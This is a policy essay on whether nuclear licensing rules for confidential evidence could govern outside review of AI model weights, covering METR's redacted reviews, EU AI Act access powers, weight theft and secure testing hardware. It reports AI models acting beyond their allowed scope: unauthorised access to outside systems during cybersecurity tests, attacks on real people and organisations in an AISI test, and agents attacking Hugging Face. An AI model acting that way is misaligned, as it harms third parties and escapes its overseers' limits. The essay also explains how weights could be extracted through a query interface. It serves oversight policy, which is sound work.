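Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

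Counting redactions is a poor way to judge a reviewer's freedom. Anthropic cut nothing from the earlier misalignment review, although it could have blocked publication. Under the new terms, it cut most of the best evidence but could not block METR's conclusions. Reviewers with deeper access see more secrets, so their public reports may contain more gaps. Because METR has the right to describe those gaps, readers can at least tell which conclusions they are taking on trust.

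The same project revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is consistent with 1.97, but most readers would imagine a smaller number.

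In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other developers have also accepted outside reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

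Preparing for a review can expose problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

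Developers have some reason to worry about a reviewer's security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### What government institutes receive

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. In 2025 Anthropic described giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early versions of its safeguards, documents about their design, and the scores its filters assigned to each request. The scores let a tester see how close an attack came to succeeding and adjust the next attempt. This is more than an ordinary customer gets, but it exposes the filters around the model, not its weights.

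AISI has also received models with safeguards turned off. In a test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual protections against cyber misuse were disabled, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

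Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, AISI could run the model again to study the cause. In October, it reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and that the model attacked just as often. That result weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. For this experiment, AISI needed only a working copy of the scenario and permission to keep using the model, not access to the weights.

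The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements are also voluntary. Neither institute has published an example of testing in which it held a closed model's weights.

### Which access rules are binding

| Provision | Access it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. | Binding, with fines |
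| EU AI Act, Article 78 | None, but it requires officials and experts to protect what they see. | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. | Voluntary to sign |
| White House Accord | Companies promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. | Discussion draft in Congress |

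Article 92 is the strongest of these provisions. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to determine whether its provider complies with the Act, if documents have not settled the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

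The article does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" include tools that read activations or fine-tune the model, since some risks cannot be detected without them. A developer could reply that access through an interface is enough. The outcome would probably depend on whether the Commission could explain why it needed deeper access to answer a specific question.

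Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who applies the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. This strengthens the Commission's position, because a developer cannot refuse access simply by saying that its model is a trade secret. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must have adequate cybersecurity. They must also delete the data when they no longer need it, whereas the NRC keeps the documents behind its decisions.

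Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. It mentions three standards for evaluators' access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, and they expect the standards to change over time. On their reading, a company could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators query a model while telling them very little about it.

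Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Agreeing to hire auditors does not settle whether they may test unreleased models, read internal results or publish unfavourable findings.

The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, is the proposal in Congress closest to METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up government evaluations of advanced models. None of the three is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (December 2026), so they would not begin before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the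 bill immediately.

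## Which nuclear rules would work for AI model weights and which would not

Reactor licensing and AI testing both depend on companies showing outsiders things they would rather keep secret. The case for the nuclear arrangement rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can judge the safety of the product from public material alone.
2. Laws and contracts can make reviewers keep what they see secret.
3. If a secret leaks anyway, the damage is limited.
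4. The developer has to cooperate, because it needs the regulator's permission.
5. The public can rely on the reviewers' conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

If all five are true, the regulator should see whatever it needs and the public should get a reasoned conclusion. All five are roughly true for reactors. For AI models, the need for secret evidence is at least as great, but a leak could do much more harm, and American developers need no licence to release a model.

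### How weights differ from a design

A design document describes a reactor, whereas weights are the working product, in a file that is easy to move. A hypothetical model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A line that carries one gigabit per second would transmit it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At 100 gigabits per second, it would take 80 seconds. A plant operator that counts its nuclear fuel can discover that some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

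| | Reactor design documents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets | Instructions and data for a product that takes years to build | A product that runs at once |
| How reviewers examine it | They read it and repeat the calculations. | They run the model, probe it and sometimes alter it. |
| Main harm from a leak | Rivals save money. | Rivals save money, and criminals or hostile states can use the model without safeguards. |
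| How long it stays current | Often for many years | Often for months |

Reviewers cannot learn how a model behaves by reading its weights the way they would read a fuel report. The kind of reading room where NRC staff can open files but not copy them is therefore not enough for reviewing AI models. Reviewers also need computing power and permission to run new tests.

AI reviewers also have a reason to keep their test questions secret, because a model can learn to pass a test if its developer trains it on the questions, even by accident. The NRC doesn't have this problem with reactors, so it can send a vendor its questions in writing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Some evaluators therefore want to hide their questions from the developer while the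 developer hides its weights from them.

The last row of the table raises a timing problem. NRC staff took about 41 months after accepting NuScale's first application to finish the safety evaluation. A developer that released a model every four months would release ten in that time. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 60-day review that starts when the model is ready would use up a third of it.

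Topical reports could save some of this time. A developer could get its monitoring system approved once and cite the approval for later models, as reactor vendors do with the computer codes they use to analyze accidents. But a monitor that catches a weak model may not catch a stronger one, so the approval would have to state the model abilities it covers. Reviewers would still have to test each new model's abilities.

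### Is public material enough?

The best objection to demanding private evidence is that the public can test many AI models itself, which it cannot do with reactors. Millions of people can question a chatbot and report what goes wrong.

Public testing is useful, but it can't start until a model is released, and it usually covers only the version with safeguards. Bennett argues in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that the most serious future risks are likely to arise before then, when a company uses its best models internally to develop their successors.

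Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that questioning it cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model does not pander. If the auditor examines the internal activations and finds no way to tell a conservative user from a liberal one, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently, though not proof, since the auditor's method might have missed the distinction.

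So the premise holds for AI, but that does not mean every reviewer needs the weights. METR used transcripts to learn why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bennett sensibly proposes that supervisors should be able to see the evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or should rely on, in proportion to its importance to the safety argument. Reviewers need to test the model without safeguards if the developer argues that it is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, and they need the activations if the developer argues from those. The NRC's docket rule similarly makes the vendor submit whatever supports a safety finding.

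### Can reviewers keep the secret?

NRC employees who leak trade secrets risk prison, and contractors sign agreements. A private AI evaluator has usually signed only a contract with the developer. Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing from financial auditing, where American auditors must register with a public board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. They think auditors might be less likely than employees to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers. But they doubt that a company could, without legal backing, give visiting auditors reasons to obey its security rules as strong as those its employees have.

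A harder problem is that a confidentiality agreement does not stop an honest reviewer from losing a file or having it stolen. Tlaie and Farrell describe an evaluator who stores login details carelessly, a criminal who tricks an evaluator into revealing a password, and a government that breaks into the evaluation system to steal the weights.

The best approach is to let reviewers use the weights without giving them a copy. Confidentiality rules then need to cover only what reviewers learn, such as test results and details of the safeguards, and the nuclear rules work well for that kind of information. A promise of secrecy is useful for the weights themselves only in addition to technical protection.

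Reviewers and developers will also disagree about particular requests. Casper and colleagues want a procedure in which a developer can object and someone else decides. The NRC's hearing process includes such a procedure, in which judges settle disputes over access to withheld documents. An evaluator working under a private contract has nobody comparable to turn to. The contract also should not stop a reviewer from reporting a danger to the authorities. Tlaie and Farrell warn that confidentiality terms must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. Both Californian and EU law provide this protection, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

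### How much damage would a leak do?

Section 2.390 treats a vendor's design mainly as a commercial secret. That description fits the weights of a very capable model poorly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks or help someone create a new pandemic.

The same article puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the scale comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular that identified 38 ways to attack a developer. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for level 5, which is meant to resist top-priority operations by the world's strongest cyber powers.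 Any access for reviewers adds another route into systems that such a power can probably already enter.

The rules for safeguards information are therefore a better guide for protecting AI model weights than the rules for proprietary information. The owner cannot waive the protection, and the background checks would suit anyone who might gain access to the weights.

The rules for safeguards information fit AI model weights imperfectly. The NRC cannot apply its nuclear rules to AI companies, so Congress would have to create a new category. Safeguards information consists mostly of details that would help a thief, such as the position of alarms, while weights are what the thief wants to steal, which makes them more like enriched uranium than a security plan. A developer could also use a security label to hide an embarrassing test result, so the category should cover the weights and the details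 of their protection, but not everything a developer knows about its model's faults.

A different objection draws on Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees, and that freely available models may soon be good enough for most purposes. If a free model will match a stolen one in six months, the theft gives the thief only a six-month lead.

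Six months could still be very valuable to an attacker, because software companies need that time to find and fix flaws in their products. But the objection is a good reason to relax protection as a model ages. Unlike Section 2.390, a rule for weights could require a review every six months and lower the protection once anyone can download an equally capable model.

### Does the developer have to cooperate?

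A reactor vendor that withholds evidence risks having its application denied, as the NRC denied Oklo's because of missing information. AI developers in the United States face no comparable licensing decision. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) notes that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and ruled out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

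The government can still put pressure on developers. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that AI companies felt they needed to keep the administration happy, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Informal pressure may produce cooperation, but without licensing, the developer does not know what evidence would be enough, and the public gets no record of what the government saw or why it was satisfied.

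Koonin, a physicist and former energy official, doubts that even a formal supervisor would have enough power. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, spread its work among several countries or publish its model.

This threat is weaker than it sounds for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. Such a company would lose much of its income by giving the weights away, and moving its offices would not free it from the law in the countries where its customers live. Hyperdimensional observes that the current investment in data centres is based on the assumption of customers all over the world. The European Commission's power to demand access for evaluations also relies on companies needing customers abroad. Koonin's objection is stronger for a group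 that does not need customers.

Governments have several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, and sketched three schemes for AI:

- Congress could require security standards for high-risk developers, with inspections, fines and the power to suspend operations.
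- The government could buy AI services only from developers that meet its standards.
- Companies could set up their own certification body.

They expected the first scheme to provide the most security and cost the industry the most. Their schemes are meant to protect against theft, but a legislature could add a requirement for reviewer access to any of them. In *Send Them In*, Leicht wants the US government to secure outside evaluators' access to the leading developers, so that evaluators no longer depend on an invitation.

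*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could lawfully require approval for frontier models, and cites the NRC as one of three examples. Developers would have to make a safety case before development began. A reactor vendor can make a similar case in its preliminary safety analysis because it can calculate how the plant should behave. An AI developer cannot predict an untrained model's abilities in as much detail, so an early approval could cover its security and testing plans but not the safety of the finished model.

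### Can the public trust a conclusion based on secret evidence?

People who cannot see a vendor's test data can still read the NRC's reasons and the ACRS's letters, and they know that a court can examine the record. This is a reasonable basis for trust as long as the reviewers are independent. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that a series of White House orders since 2025 has reduced the NRC's independence. The November 2026 rule would also narrow the ACRS's work. If the paper is right, this basis for trust is weakening even for reactors.

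Experts do not agree on how to measure an AI model's safety. Bennett contrasts this with nuclear power, where engineers estimate core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Two competent teams can dispute that estimate, but they know what they are estimating. So when an AI reviewer calls a risk "low", readers need to know what the reviewer means and what finding would have changed the rating.

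Technology can remove the need to trust a developer about which model was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test on protected hardware that signs a record of the result. The record includes hashes of the weights and the test program. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Customers could later check that the model answering them is the one that passed, so a developer could not substitute a less cautious one.

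Reactor licensing has a slower version of this check, the inspections a plant must pass under a combined licence before it operates. Comparing two hashes takes only a moment but is much stricter, because even a harmless update produces a different hash, so regulators would have to decide which updates need a new review. The signed record shows only which test ran on which model, so someone still has to judge whether the test was any good.

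### Rooms, interfaces and protected hardware

Proposals for secure access aim to let reviewers work on the weights without taking them away. The simplest option is an on-site room, where the developer gives reviewers a computer inside its own security system. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as escorts for visitors, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file they open. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

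Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site reviews but in 2025 called them "currently unfeasible" because no international authority could require them and governments would fear espionage. These are serious obstacles to foreign inspections, but a company can still invite reviewers in its own country, as Anthropic did with METR in 2026.

Having reviewers work in a secured room protects model weights better than it protects know-how. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its discoveries about training exist in code, documents and people's heads. A visiting reviewer can learn of these discoveries from a conversation or a screen. Reviewers who work beside a company's employees for months may also come to share their outlook.

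**Controlled interfaces** let reviewers work from elsewhere while the developer's computers do the calculations. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which reviewers get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real one. The difficulty is deciding what the interface may send back. One step in a model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce another list, *y*:

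y = Wx

If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, a reviewer who collects 10,000 sufficiently different pairs of *x* and *y* can put them into two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate

W = YX⁻¹

If *y* is equally long, this reveals 100 million weights without anyone opening the file. A reactor vendor has the same problem when readers can use a published graph to recover coefficients that the vendor deleted from the text.

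The developer can limit how much data leaves its system. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to extract the one-terabyte model, or 500 if the weights were rounded to half a byte each. That limit would hardly affect a reviewer who only wants the model's written answers, since a gigabyte holds hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words). But a reviewer who studies activations would soon reach the limit. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations in each, every token produces two megabytes of data, so the daily allowance would cover 500 tokens, about a page of text. The reviewer would have to do the analysis on the developer's computers, where the developer might be able to watch.

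**Protected hardware** could prevent that. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way across a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how "confidential computing" keeps data in an isolated part of the processor while the computer works on it. Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are secret, and test questions that the evaluators wanted to hide from Google. The method works as follows:

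1. One side starts a protected machine in a data centre. Its processor contains a secret key from the factory.
2. The processor calculates hashes of the software on the machine and signs them. Both sides check that the machine is running the software they expect.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, part of which may stay hidden if it can use only approved operations. Google sends the encrypted weights and the evaluators send the encrypted questions.
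4. The machine runs the test, releases the results that both sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

The evaluators came from AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and used unpublished questions from a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test. The protection adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work, and the legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the hardware.

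The pilot still required much trust in Google. Some of its software was too hard to adapt for inspection, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud service and ran the service that verified the machine's signed report. An independent verifier would make the arrangement more convincing.

Size is another obstacle. The pilot used one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the hypothetical one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights, and all the connections between them would need protection. An alternative, homomorphic encryption, would let a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

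The three methods suit different work. Protected hardware is best for a fixed test with secret questions. It is awkward for an investigation in which each result leads to a new experiment, because both sides have to approve every change to the code. Reviewers would make more progress on such an investigation in a room at the developer's offices. An interface is convenient for routine tests repeated on each new model.

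### Sorting one developer's files

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a regulator with powers like the NRC's must decide where five kinds of material belong.

| Material | Where it belongs | Closest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Published, with marked deletions | Non-proprietary version |
| Internal test results | Submitted but withheld, with the totals published | Docket rule and Section 2.390 |
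| Safeguard design | Submitted but withheld, for a few screened readers | Safeguards information |
| Training method | Inspected on the developer's premises | Regulatory audit |
| Weights | Inspected on the developer's premises | None fits completely |

**The risk report** contains the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to release. The public needs this report for the same reason it needs the public version of a reactor's safety analysis. The developer can delete a sensitive passage but should mark the gap and give a reason, as Westinghouse does with its brackets and letters. A deletion should not change the reader's impression. If the full report describes a risk as "just below" a warning threshold, the developer should not shorten that to "below" in the public version.

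The internal test results support the safety finding, so the regulator needs its own copy. That copy should leave out any transcript containing a working attack on real software, which should stay on the developer's premises until someone has repaired the flaw. Suppose the model broke into 46 of 200 simulated networks. The developer should publish both numbers, which give a success rate of 23 per cent with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. It can withhold the test tasks because future models might otherwise learn them in training, which would be a rational basis for secrecy under Section 2.390.

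**The safeguard design** resembles a nuclear plant's security plan. The public may know that a plant has guards and alarms, but not when the guards change shifts. Likewise, the developer can disclose that a filter checks every request and how often testers got past it. It should withhold the filter's exact settings and any bypass it has not yet fixed. The regulator should keep a copy of the design, as the NRC does with security plans, so it can compare the design with what happens in a later incident.

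**The training method** is very valuable to competitors, and Bennett expects supervisors to have little interest in the algorithms. But part of the method may matter. For example, a developer might say that its model had no incentive to hide its intentions in its private reasoning, because training never penalised what the model wrote there. A reviewer would have to check the training code to verify this. The developer could then confirm the fact in a signed one-page statement, as happens after a reactor audit, and the code would stay where it is.

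Regulatory audits would work for model weights because they let reviewers examine material without copying it. The background checks used for safeguards information would also suit those reviewers. The docket rule would not work because it would require the regulator to hold the evidence for its finding, including a copy of the weights that thieves could target.

The regulator could instead keep a hash of the weights (only 32 bytes in a common format), along with the test programs and their results. The developer would have to preserve the exact model and let reviewers run it again. This gives the regulator less assurance than holding a copy. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of it. A duty to preserve the model would therefore need a penalty, and Section 2.390 is no guide here, because the NRC can keep the documents itself.

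### The published debate

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties rather than reactor licensing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups. Three cover the early history of nuclear technology, international security, and international institutions. Only the fourth, which is relatively new, covers safety regulation within a country.

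*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) was an early criticism of the comparison, published after OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general had proposed an agency like the IAEA. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is useful in almost every industry and has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. Koonin argues that inspections would also be harder because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather.

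These are strong objections to a treaty that tries to stop AI from spreading, but they have little bearing on whether a government reviewer may read a known company's test results in confidence. Koonin recommends that American developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, and that a government body have confidential access to those records, though he warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater". Horowitz and Kahn prefer the Food and Drug Administration as a model, and it also reviews companies' confidential data.

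One of Koonin's objections does affect reactor-style review. He thinks safety tests as a condition of release are unlikely to work, because AI models have so many uses and risks. NRC staff can work through a long but manageable list of accidents for a machine that makes electricity, but no such list exists for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and runs other programs. Reviewers with complete access could therefore reach a sound conclusion about one danger, such as cyberattacks, but could not call the model safe in general.

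Hatz defends the comparison partly because of such differences, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz also argues that the early plans for international control of atomic energy can encourage people to consider bolder policies. According to Hatz, supporters of AI chip controls acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls.

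Other defenders of nuclear comparisons borrow from the power industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on the industry's compensation rules and on how plant operators manage risk, and explicitly leaves out the arms race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports several institutions modeled on nuclear ones, but acknowledges that countries developed their nuclear power regulation over seventy years.

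Bennett defends close supervision like that in nuclear power but thinks finance is the more instructive example. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document at any time and follow a company continuously. This suits a business that changes every few months better than a review tied to one application does. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American frontier AI companies, so teams of that size would need at most 120 people. However, the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them.
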